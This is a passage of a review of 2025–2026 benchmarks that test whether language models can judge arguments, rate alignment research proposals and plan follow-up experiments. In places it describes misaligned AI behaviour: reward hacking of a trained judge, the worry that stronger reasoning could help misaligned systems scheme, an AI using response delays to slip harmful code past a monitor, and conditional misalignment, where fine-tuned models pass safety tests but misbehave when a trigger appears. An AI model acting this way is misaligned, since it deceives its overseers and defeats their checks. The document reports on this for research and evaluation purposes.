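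### Did a trained judge learn to follow arguments?

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an attempt to improve a model's judgement directly by fine-tuning it on LMCA's expert ratings. The researchers used Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, and asked it to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9 and no written reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could take the average of the ten digits, weighted by probability, as its rating. Training then moved probability towards the experts' rating and the digits near it, so the penalty was smaller for a near miss than for a large error. This method needs only the ratings. Training the model on good written reasoning would have required experts to write it for every critique, which takes far longer than giving a score.

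The researchers measured how often a judge put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, weighting each mistake by how far apart experts had placed the two. Training reduced this error on unseen critiques in all five data splits and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. They trained for longer on one split, where the error fell from 0.111 to 0.053.

That longer run used only 262 rated critiques. Expert ratings are a kind of annotation, so this is modest evidence that curating a corpus helps, at least when developers can train on it. However, Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 in a separate small evaluation without such training, so a stronger model seems to have helped about as much as the annotations.

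Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one split of the data, the test set had 58 model-written critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or below. Before training, Qwen gave these an average of 0.72 and rated 29% of them 0.9 or higher. It rated only 10% of the equally poor human-written critiques that highly. After training, it rated no poor critique of either kind 0.9 or higher. The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the model-written critiques were unusually deceptive, since many were chosen for the dataset because automated judges disagreed about them or overrated them.

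The trained judge might have learned to mark down prose that looks machine-made. To test this, the researchers had it rate reworded versions of the critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained model, which it would have lost if it had relied on the original wording. The results on Mandarin translations were less clear, since the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five divisions. Longer training greatly improved the Mandarin results on the one division where the researchers tried it, but that was not one of the two where the trained judge had done worse.

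Some surface cues, such as length, survive both rewording and translation. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, while model-written ones are disproportionately weak. They suspect that a judge could do well on LMCA by noticing such differences alone. The trained judge must have learned more than wording, but these tests don't show whether it follows the arguments. A better test would compare only critiques of similar length by the same kind of author. The material for part of this test already exists, because *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tested other models on a version of LMCA with 763 critiques, all written by humans. It used one expert's ratings and a scoring rule in which lower is better, so its results can't be compared with those on the index.

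The researchers who trained the judge hope to use judges like it to train models to *produce* better conceptual reasoning. They expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, since a model could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. williawa (2026) argues against this work in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, claiming that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what makes current AI systems safe. On this view, the systems are already somewhat misaligned, and better conceptual reasoning would help turn that misalignment into scheming, in which an AI hides its aims and works towards them. Supporters of the work accept that it could speed up scheming but expect it to speed up safety research more. This disagreement is itself a conceptual question, which no benchmark score can settle.

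### From rating arguments to criticising research

A high LMCA score shows that a model's ratings resemble those of a small group of careful people, especially Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. The other raters together scored fewer than half. On one critique about the nature of freedom, Cooper gave an overall score of 0.35 and three colleagues gave between 0.70 and 0.78. The four scores average 0.63, but if Cooper had been the only rater, a model whose score was close to the other three would have lost points. Such disagreements were rare in the 52-critique check, but all the raters came from the same circle of researchers, and people from other traditions might disagree with them more often.

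Much of the dataset also concerns other subjects. In an early version, only a small minority of the critiques dealt with AI safety or decision theory, although the group planned to increase the share. Skill at judging arguments about voting systems or free will probably carries over somewhat to theoretical alignment work, but less to experimental papers, where the flaw may lie in the data, the code or a missing control. Several of the later criticisms of the emergent misalignment experiments were of this type, and a model could do very well on LMCA without ever raising them.

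LMCA does not test the use of literature either. Its raters often found it hard to decide how much background knowledge to assume, for example whether to mark a critique down because of well-known replies that neither text mentions. Cooper and colleagues take this as support for their view that arguments are easier to rate when the surrounding debate is presented with them. If they are right, a curated summary of known objections and replies might also improve a model's judgement. This would be easy to test by having models rate the same critiques with and without such a summary, but nobody has reported doing it.

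In LMCA, a model rates an objection it is given, but a useful critic also has to come up with objections. Drucker and Mahowald studied a task closer to real criticism, in which one copy of a model invents counterexamples to a proposed definition and another copy repairs the definition. Across 20 concepts and thousands of rounds, experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid.

A good judge could partly make up for a weak critic by filtering its output. Suppose a model writes 50 objections to an alignment proposal and 5 are sound. If a judge passes 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the rest, the researcher receives 4 sound objections and 4 or 5 bad ones. Reading those is a far better use of an hour than reading all 50, but the researcher still has to work out which ones are sound, and the judge can't add an important objection that the critic missed.

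## Can they judge which alignment research proposals are worth pursuing?

Research judgement, often called research taste, is the ability to tell in advance which questions, proposals or experiments are worth pursuing. It is harder to test than the ability to judge a finished argument, because nobody yet knows what the experiment will find or whether anyone will use the result.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) introduced the first benchmark of how well models judge which AI safety research proposals are worth pursuing. It measures how often a model prefers the same proposals as experienced safety researchers do.

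### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated 135 proposals for short experimental projects. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety evaluation never thought of. One proposal for answering it was to test whether the things an AI can observe while being monitored, such as response delays, help it get harmful code past the monitor.

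The rating had three steps:

1. Four researchers each scored a question's three proposals alone, from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). They also reported weak, medium or strong confidence.
2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised their own scores.

This took each researcher about ten minutes per proposal. Baig and colleagues then looked for pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both judgements after discussion. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The two proposals answer the same question in 18 of these pairs and different questions in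 the other 74.

Without this filtering, there would have been little to measure. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
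| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but it made a researcher's strong confidence a better predictor of agreement. Averaging the two partners' original scores did not have this effect. The last row rests on only 18 comparisons, although the same filter also raised agreement on proposals for different questions, from 64% to 79%.

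Baig and colleagues estimated how well a person would do on the finished benchmark using scores from people who had not discussed the proposals with whoever set the correct answer. Often no such person had scored both proposals in a pair, so they drew a score for each proposal separately and checked which was higher. The higher score matched the correct answer in 77% of the 85 pairs that did not tie. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

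### What 92 pairs can and cannot show

Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59%, and Grok 4.5 scored 58%. Claude Opus 5, which led the index of conceptual reasoning that same month, scored 51%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. The newest of these models is from July 2026, so later ones may do better.

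If a model's true accuracy is *p* and it judges *n* independent pairs, the standard error of its score is

*SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]*.

For *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 92, the standard error is 5.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so Fable 5's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The standard error of the difference between two such models is √2 times as large, about 7.2 points, so their scores have to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only three of the other 18 models score that far below Fable 5. Distinguishing a 60% model from a 55% one by the same standard would take around 750 pairs.

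These figures are approximate. All the models judged the same pairs, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise. But many pairs share a proposal, so the 92 pairs carry less information than 92 independent ones would.

The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%. If they had all tossed coins, the best would on average have scored about 60% and the worst about 40%. The ranking is therefore almost no evidence of which model has better judgement, and a leaderboard based on it would be misleading.

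The evidence of some skill is slightly better for Fable 5. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answer different questions, when it could see those questions. It also scored 62% on the 52 pairs that remain after removing the four most common proposals. But both sets of pairs come from the same small dataset, so the two results are not independent confirmations.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is larger than the margin of error, which is about 13 points. But on the 52 less repetitive pairs, the estimate for humans falls to 70%, and the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favours the humans, who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged alone. After readers objected to this, one of the benchmark's creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed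 the proposals.

### What changed the scores

Reasoning effort made the clearest difference, but only for Fable 5, which rose from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. When it had to score one proposal at a time, it rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats.

Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by an average of about 25 percentage points, though order should make no difference. For Fable 5, the average change was 4 points. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower, even though Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders.

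The original question distracted the models. Both researchers and models were instructed to judge the proposals on their merits, since all of them answered the question well enough. When two proposals answered the same question, models still based 42% of their written justifications mainly on how well each one answered it. Fable 5 got only 31% of these pairs right. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points, but with 18 such pairs, that is only about three more correct answers per model.

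*Instructions and examples* had mixed effects. Baig and colleagues tried giving models the researchers' scoring guide (the rubric), a set of the researchers' past judgements, both, or neither:

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
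| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The rubric helped all five models at least a little. The examples helped GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 but hurt Opus 5, and the models' explanations suggest why the examples were unreliable. One model reasoned that a certain researcher usually marks down projects built on synthetic data and likes measurements of real security problems. Guessing one person's habits like this would be little use for judging a new kind of proposal. The main results therefore use the rubric alone.

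A rubric and a file of past judgements are both written guidance, so this is a small test of whether better documents improve judgement. The rubric's effect is encouraging, although most individual changes are within the margin of error. The models did not receive related papers or a summary of what the field already knows.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 summarise 129 disagreements and assign each a main cause.

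| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| Other | 19% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| The text confused both researchers | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |

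The 9% is about a dozen cases, and better organised literature would most obviously help with these. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a project on whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces, calling it a natural first step. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal, citing research that jailbroken models sometimes lie. The first researcher had not seen relevant papers. They still ranked the proposals differently after talking it through.

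The true share may be higher than 9%, because an important paper could not come up in the discussion if neither researcher knew of it, and an existing experiment might have settled some of the disputes about how well a technique generalises. But literature would help little in the 21% of cases where researchers wanted different things from a project.

Another result suggests that the models' main problem was also one of priorities. Baig and colleagues asked five leading models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' novelty ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. The models mostly preferred whichever proposal they considered more important, and their importance ratings had little to do with the researchers' choices. So the models could already recognise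 novelty, the quality for which knowledge of the literature should matter most, but they gave it little weight even though the researchers seemed to value it.

### Predicting which idea will work

Research judgement also includes predicting whether an idea will work, and these predictions can be checked against experimental results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) uses pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model. The task was to say which idea did better on most of the benchmarks in the conference paper. Every test pair included at least one idea that appeared after the training cut-off of GPT-4.1, the main model in the study.

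Without special training, GPT-4.1 got about 52% right. It got 77% of 1,585 test pairs right after it was fine-tuned on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and given a retrieval system that supplied summaries of older papers. With that many test pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points.

Wen and colleagues describe 52% as no better than guessing, but their scoring makes this hard to judge. They asked the model about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and gave credit only if it picked the winner both times. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the same rule and puts the score for random guessing at 25%. A model that guessed once per pair and gave the same answer in both orders would score 50%. GPT-4.1 may therefore have had some ability to pick the better idea before the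 fine-tuning.

Five researchers in natural language processing judged each of 45 pairs as a human baseline, with 25 researchers taking part in total. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best-performing researcher for each topic, after seeing the results, raised the human score to 60%. Wen and colleagues conclude that their system beats experts by a large margin. A difference of seven pairs is too small to support that conclusion, since its margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The system also got 21 of 33 unpublished ideas right (63.6%), which is promising but still compatible with guessing.

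The study includes a small test of how to present literature. On 600 of the pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42% with no papers, 39% with the abstracts of relevant papers, and 53% with question-specific summaries of the full papers. The abstracts biased it towards older ideas. This is good evidence for summarizing papers to fit the question, though fine-tuning on past outcomes then raised the score considerably further.

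Later work suggests the skill doesn't require a very large model. Mule and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on results from public leaderboards, and it predicted 77% of new pairs correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5 without such training. However, both models were right on fewer than half of the pairs outside language processing.

Current models can do something similar with no special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on predicting the effects of 269 proposed changes to small machine learning programs. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, 69% of the time. The models were much worse at predicting the size of the effect. Even Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for only about half of the variation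 in outcomes, and all five models underestimated large effects. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so part of the error may be noise in the experiments.

Records of earlier experiments can help models judge proposals much better. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked Opus 5 to rank untried changes to five AI systems. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than random, it averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records of other experiments on the same system. For one system, raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved the score from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting improved it to 0.89.

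This is some of the best evidence that AI systems lack the right documents. But the documents here are hundreds of standardised records that pair each change with its measured effect, whether it helped or not. Alignment papers seldom provide such records, so tidying up the existing literature would not produce them. Researchers would have to record and share more of their experiments, including the failures.

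### Predicting citations

A cheaper measure of a project's value is how quickly other researchers cite it. Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025), in *TastyBench*, took 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. They fitted a straight line to each paper's citations over its first 15 months,

*citations(t) = a + bt*,

and ranked the papers by the slope *b*. Models then compared the papers two at a time, based on short descriptions without results, and the comparisons produced a second ranking.

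Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at matching the citation ranking. Telling them that only citations mattered didn't help, and longer descriptions didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, but those sections often discuss the results.

Mahajan and colleagues conclude that these models do not have superhuman research taste, and their evidence supports no stronger conclusion. The study has no human baseline, and citations also depend on the researchers' fame and computing power. All the papers had at least 20 citations, so the test can't show whether a model would recognise a failure. Citation counts would be a particularly poor measure for alignment research, since forum posts may attract few formal citations.

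### Why a good forecaster can fail at TASTE

Opus 5 ranked untried experiments fairly well in Wang and colleagues' study but scored close to chance on TASTE. Kimi K3 was the weakest of five forecasters in Bansal and colleagues' study but came second on TASTE. TASTE has so few pairs that these differences could be partly luck, but there are also good reasons to expect them.

The main difference between forecasting results and judging proposals is that a forecaster is told what counts as success. In the study by Wen and colleagues, both ideas aim at the same goal, and success is measured by a benchmark. In most TASTE pairs, the goals differ. For the project on whether an AI can use response delays to evade a monitor, a model might correctly predict that the delays help very little. To judge the proposal, it would also have to decide whether this finding would change how anyone builds monitors,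 and whether that matters more than the question in the other proposal.

It is also easier to train models to forecast outcomes than to judge proposals. Published papers contain thousands of outcomes, and fine-tuning on them improved forecasting substantially. Nobody has a comparable record of which alignment projects turned out to be worth the time, and TASTE's labels are too few and too noisy to replace one. The models that scored low on TASTE had no such training, so their scores are weak evidence of how good a trained model could become.

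### Is agreement the same as quality?

A model could score well on TASTE just by learning what a certain group of researchers likes. All ten raters came through two organisations in the same community, and one of them set the correct answer for 38 of the 92 pairs. The rubric describes a top-scoring idea as one that would make a good post on Anthropic's alignment blog. In the main version of the test, the models were told to predict a particular researcher's scores and ignore their own taste. A model with better judgement than the raters would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

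Baig and colleagues reply that the hardest research questions have no other standard to measure against, so they looked for cases where people agree. They also argue that a model that predicts expert judgements well would be useful because it could provide some of the feedback researchers now get from each other. This is a reasonable defence of the benchmark as a test of whether a model can replace a colleague's first opinion, though it doesn't show that the opinion is right.

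The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Each agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time, but each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with it 69% of the time. The majority was right only about half the time. Since the experts' agreement was so weak, these results are better evidence that forecasting is hard than that researchers follow a mistaken convention.

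A more direct check would be to carry out a sample of the proposals, including some that the raters disliked, and have other researchers assess the results without knowing the original scores. This would be expensive, since the raters had four-month projects in mind. It would still rely on human opinion about which results matter, but people would be judging real findings.

### Would better taste help safety in particular?

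Some people object that the benchmark might instead work too well. One critic argued online that TASTE was almost the same as a benchmark of general research taste, and that Anthropic could use it to make its models better at all AI research. Faster progress in AI capabilities would leave less time to solve alignment. This resembles williawa's argument against improving models' conceptual reasoning.

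One of the benchmark's creators replied that companies will train models on research tasks with clear scores anyway, since tests for these are easier to build. It remains uncertain whether that skill carries over to research whose value is hard to check, including much safety research. In the creator's view, TASTE is useful mainly for showing how far models have progressed on such research and for giving others a method for collecting better human judgements. The creator also doubted that training towards one hard-to-check benchmark would improve models much on others, since models would probably be much stronger already if it did. The creator conceded that this could change, and that a large collection of such benchmarks might help companies find training methods that work more generally.

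The reply is persuasive about the immediate risk, because 92 pairs are too few to improve a model's general research ability much. But limited transfer would also reduce the benefit. If training towards TASTE doesn't improve judgement about research on AI capabilities, it may also fail to improve judgement about theoretical alignment work, which the benchmark leaves out.

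## Given an alignment paper, can they work out what to do next?

After a surprising finding, a researcher has to decide which experiments would convince a sceptic and which might explain the result. Published papers record these decisions, so experimenters can hide that part of a paper and see whether a model fills it in, without asking a panel of researchers to rate anything.

### Hiding a paper's experiments

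Dani Roytburg and a co-author built a test of this kind from four alignment papers and posted it in July 2026. LessWrong's *Research Taste* page, which collects posts on how to choose research, lists it as *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* The test has four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 extracts the paper's claims and labels each one as primary (the headline finding), supporting (controls and extensions) or exploratory (attempts to explain the finding). In the emergent misalignment paper, for example, the broad effect of insecure code is the primary claim and the secure-code control is a supporting one.
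2. Opus removes every claim except the primary one, along with any mention of the others in the abstract, introduction and appendix.
3. The model under test reads what is left and proposes between 4 and 64 missing experiments. For each, it states what to vary, what to measure and what a result would establish.
4. Opus compares the proposals with the hidden claims. A proposal matches only if it varies the same thing or builds the same control. It can still match if it predicts the opposite result.

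The score is called *claims recovered at k*. If *H* is the set of hidden claims and *P* the model's *k* proposals, it is

*R(k) = the number of claims in H that at least one proposal in P matches*.

If ten of a model's 64 proposals match one hidden control and an eleventh matches another, the model scores 2. The other 53 proposals don't lower the score, however poor they are. The score therefore shows whether the right experiments are on the list, but a researcher also has to pick them out or run all 64.

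### Four papers, seven models

The four papers cover different subjects. *Model Spec Midtraining* is about teaching a model a written set of values partway through training, so that it later generalises in line with them. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, is about whether models can tell when their earlier messages have been inserted or edited, a technique many safety tests use. *Alignment Pretraining* is about how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour, and *Conditional Misalignment* follows up on the emergent misalignment finding.

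Each of seven models tried each paper four times. With 64 proposals, the results were:

| Paper | Hidden claims | Found by at least one model | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec Midtraining | 8 | 8 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
| Prefill Awareness | 12 | 10 | 5.0 to 8.8 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 9 | 7 | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| Conditional Misalignment | 7 | 2 | 1.2 to 2.0 |

Roytburg's main conclusion is that the share of claims recovered varied more across papers (standard deviation 0.158) than across models (0.112).

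This conclusion depends heavily on *Conditional Misalignment*, on which every model did badly. The other three papers were about equally hard, with the average model recovering between 45% and 55% of the hidden claims in each. The models differed more, with averages over those three papers ranging from 37% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68% for GPT-5.5.

Newer or larger models did not always do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on all four papers, although the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. Of the 8 exploratory claims across the four papers, Fable 5 recovered an average of 2.0, Opus 4.8 about 1, and GPT-5.5 4.2, though more than half of GPT-5.5's came from the prefill paper. Two of the 8 claims did not appear in any model's list.

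### The connection that no model made

Models could see only one finding from *Conditional Misalignment*. The researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous recipes for fish. The fine-tuned models gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but misalignment appeared when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. It was worse in models trained on a larger share of poisonous recipes. Conditional misalignment means that a model behaves well unless something in the context resembles its bad training data.

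Models recovered two of the seven hidden claims. One came from varying the proportion of bad data, and the other from testing whether further safety training removes the trigger. Both experiments are natural next steps for anyone who has read about the recipes.

The remaining five claims were about inoculation prompting, a technique for training on bad data without making a model bad in general. During training, the developer adds a prompt that calls for the bad behaviour, such as an instruction to act as an evil assistant. The model learns to misbehave when asked to, and mostly behaves well once the prompt is gone. *Conditional Misalignment* reports that models trained this way pass a standard safety evaluation but misbehave when the context contains a suitable trigger.

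Mixing in harmless recipes ties the bad behaviour to fish, and inoculation prompting ties it to an instruction. In both cases, a standard test can miss the behaviour because it leaves out the cue. This link is fairly simple once someone points it out. The seven models produced up to 1,792 proposals for this paper at the largest budget alone, but none of them mentioned inoculation prompting.

Their other ideas were often good. Opus 4.8 proposed testing words at increasing distances in meaning from "fish", to find out whether the trigger was a few exact words or a whole topic. GPT-5.5 suggested reversing the recipes, so that the fish dishes were safe and all the others were poisonous. Sonnet 4.6 proposed giving the finished model to a tester who knew nothing about its training, to see whether they could find the trigger. Any of these could be a worthwhile experiment, but none earned a point.

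Roytburg then revealed the connection by showing GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 one of the five inoculation claims as an established finding and asking them to predict the other four. Across 35 runs, all three models now sometimes suggested repeating the experiment on the paper's other harmful dataset, which trains a model to take on a Hitler persona, but only in about one run in four. Fable 5 also recovered a claim about insecure code framed as educational. No run produced the last two claims, one about a way to reduce the problem and the other about training on a model's written reasoning.

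### Missing papers or missing connections?

Showing the models the inoculation finding helped a little, mostly with the experiment closest to the one they had been shown. It should have helped much more if they had only been missing the relevant document. This suggests that better access to the literature would not have been enough here.

The evidence is still weak, because the instructions may have kept models from proposing ideas from outside the paper. Each model had to predict the experiments the authors had most likely run and base every proposal on the paper's actual models, datasets and methods. A model could reasonably have left out inoculation prompting as outside the paper's scope. Roytburg accepts that the setup may not bring out such ideas. Some models' training data may also have been too old to cover the technique properly.

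No condition gave models the inoculation papers without telling them why they matter. If models linked the two lines of work in such a condition, the problem would have been access to the literature. If they did not, a curator might still help by writing a note that explains the link, but the curator would then have done the hard part for them.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger study in other fields, found a similar pattern. It gave six models a snapshot of the literature up to 2025 and compared their research proposals, more than 90,000 across four areas, with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models cited as diverse a range of work as the human researchers and took up the same tasks and methods, but they rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that people went on to use. The study concludes that the main bottleneck is turning a direction into a specific approach.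 Because all the models had the literature, the study can't show how much worse they would have done without it or how much better with a curated version.

### Memorisation, small samples and the answer key

Tim Hua, a researcher who was building a similar benchmark, raised several objections in the comments on Roytburg's post. The most concrete was about memorisation. Roytburg had reported that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had memorised *Alignment Pretraining*, and had excluded both from the count of claims found for that paper. But Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, before the paper, which came out in December. It was also odd that two weaker models would have memorised a paper that Fable 5 had not.

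Roytburg agreed that the check was poor. Roytburg had shown each model the masked paper and asked whether the model recognised it, and weaker models may have falsely said yes. In a new check, Roytburg gave models only a paper's title and asked them to guess the authors' surnames. No model named any author of *Alignment Pretraining*. For *Conditional Misalignment*, three models named four of the five authors, but those four had all worked on the original emergent misalignment paper, so the models could have guessed them from the subject. The other correct guesses were the common surnames Li and Wang. Roytburg corrected the post.

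Hua pointed out that remembering a paper's authors is different from remembering its experiments. A better check would be to ask a model for as many details of the paper as possible, then compare its answers with those of a model too old to have seen it. Roytburg agreed to try this. Both doubted that memorisation had affected the results much. Their doubt seems right for *Conditional Misalignment* in particular, since a model that remembered the paper should have mentioned inoculation prompting.

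Hua worried more about the sample size. Each model was run only four times on each paper, so the margins of error are wide, sometimes two claims or more in either direction, and four papers are too few to show what makes a paper predictable. Hua also suspected that the models would have done better with better instructions.

The deepest disagreement was about whether a published paper is a fair answer key. Roytburg assumed that most papers open with a headline finding and then add the experiments needed to support it. Hua thought this was often untrue and gave the example of Anthropic's paper on emotion concepts inside a language model, which could justifiably have gone in many directions. Hua's own benchmark therefore concentrated on experiments that more or less have to be run to test a paper's core claim. Roytburg replied that the emotion paper does have such a structure, but admitted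 that sorting its parts into primary, supporting and exploratory claims is subjective. Even the number of claims depends on which model extracts them, since GPT-5.5 found 1.2 to 1.5 times as many as Opus 4.8 in the same papers.

Hua hoped to share the benchmark by the end of July 2026. It was not among Hua's top posts on the Alignment Forum in early November, and there is no sign of a release elsewhere.

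### Experiments that a paper needs

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) is a benchmark for AI research in general that covers only necessary experiments. It tests whether models can plan ablations, meaning experiments that remove or change part of a method. In one task, a model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations, and a panel of language models compares them with those in the full paper. In the other, the model reads a complete conference submission and proposes two missing ablations, and the panel compares them with the ones reviewers requested.

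The best model was GPT-5.4, added in a later revision. Averaged over both tasks, it found 45% of the ablations in the answer keys, and about a third of its proposals matched one in the keys. On a small set of papers from the first task, ten PhD students in machine learning did considerably better, with an F1 score of 0.66 against 0.43, mainly because they proposed fewer ablations that weren't in the keys.

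Models were better at suggesting which component to remove than what to replace it with. The changes they proposed were often just different values for a numerical parameter. Letting a model work through the files as an agent did not help. GPT Researcher, an agent that searches the web, scored only 0.24 on the first task, but it used its default setup, so comparing it with GPT-5.4 does not isolate the effect of search.

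Abramovich and Chechik also checked the answer key by reviewing 105 ablations that GPT-5.4 had proposed. Of these, 58 matched the published ones, 7 were valuable but missing from the key, and the other 40 neither matched nor added much. The key for the second task was also fairly reliable, since authors accepted the reviewers' suggestions for 41 of 50 papers.

For ablations, a published paper is a reasonable answer key, and a model's low score mostly reflects weak proposals. This is less likely to hold for open-ended follow-ups, where several good directions may exist. Even there, differing from published work is not a good sign on average. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest marks to the *IdeaTaste* proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

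### Proposing experiments and then running them

Another way to grade proposals without an answer key is to run them. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven language-processing papers from August and September 2026, which were too new for much follow-up work to exist. Each model proposed five small experiments per paper, once alone and once as a team of several copies. The model set a success threshold for each experiment, estimated the chance of reaching it, and ranked the five. Separate agents then tried to run all 415 experiments.

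Three language models and two further judges of novelty rated 194 of the proposed experiments as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that most researchers would not have thought of. Of all the proposals, 44% matched an experiment on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone. For one paper on faster text generation, the four larger models all began with the same check of a correctness argument in the appendix, whether they worked alone or in teams.

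The models proposed quite different kinds of experiments. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced about two thirds of the non-obvious experiments that went beyond a paper. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the original work, and reviewers more often recommended a larger study for their experiments. Working in a team cost more and did not clearly improve the proposals.

The models were less good at choosing among their own ideas. In 38% of cases, their first choice was the experiment the judges valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model wrote first worked about as well. Models tended to write the obvious ideas first and then rank their ideas roughly in that order.

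Kanke's study also has something to say about reading. Before making its forecasts, each proposing agent could search the literature and study the paper's code. Kanke gave a fresh copy of the same model only the paper and the five experiment descriptions, and asked it to make the same forecasts. Kanke compared them using the Brier score, the average of

*(p − o)²*,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the experiment reached its threshold and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The two sets of forecasts differed by only 0.006, well within the margin of error, so the extra reading gave no measurable advantage. This is weaker evidence against literature than it looks. Each description had to name the closest earlier work and be detailed enough for another agent to carry out, so the fresh copy probably received much of what the first one had learned.

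Language models produced all the ratings in Kanke's study, and two of those models were also being tested. No human researchers tried the same task. The ratings may therefore be too high or fail to reflect what an expert would value.

Scores in this area also go out of date quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose successive experiments on eight fixed AI research problems, while a separate coding agent did the programming. A model counts as twice as efficient as an expert if it reaches the same score with half the computing time for experiments. By this measure, leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the trend continued, models from December 2026 would be about three times as efficient as those from July, when Roytburg ran the masking test. But *TasteVal*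 gives models the problem ready-made, so they could improve this quickly without getting better at connecting fish recipes with inoculation prompting.

### Training a model to plan the first experiment

Developers can also train models directly to plan alignment experiments. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, using about 360 project proposals from two alignment fellowship programmes. For each proposal, Haiku had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. One researcher had to be able to carry out the plan in about a week without making further design decisions, and the plan had to explain why this experiment would teach the most for the time it took.

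The feedback came from Claude Opus 4.5, which stood in for a human expert. Opus wrote a detailed report on each plan and then scored the plan from 0 to 100. A score of 50 was meant to match the work of a median alignment researcher, and 100 that of a world-class one. When Ye and Benton trained Haiku directly on these scores, using roughly 100,000 graded plans, its average score rose by 18 points.

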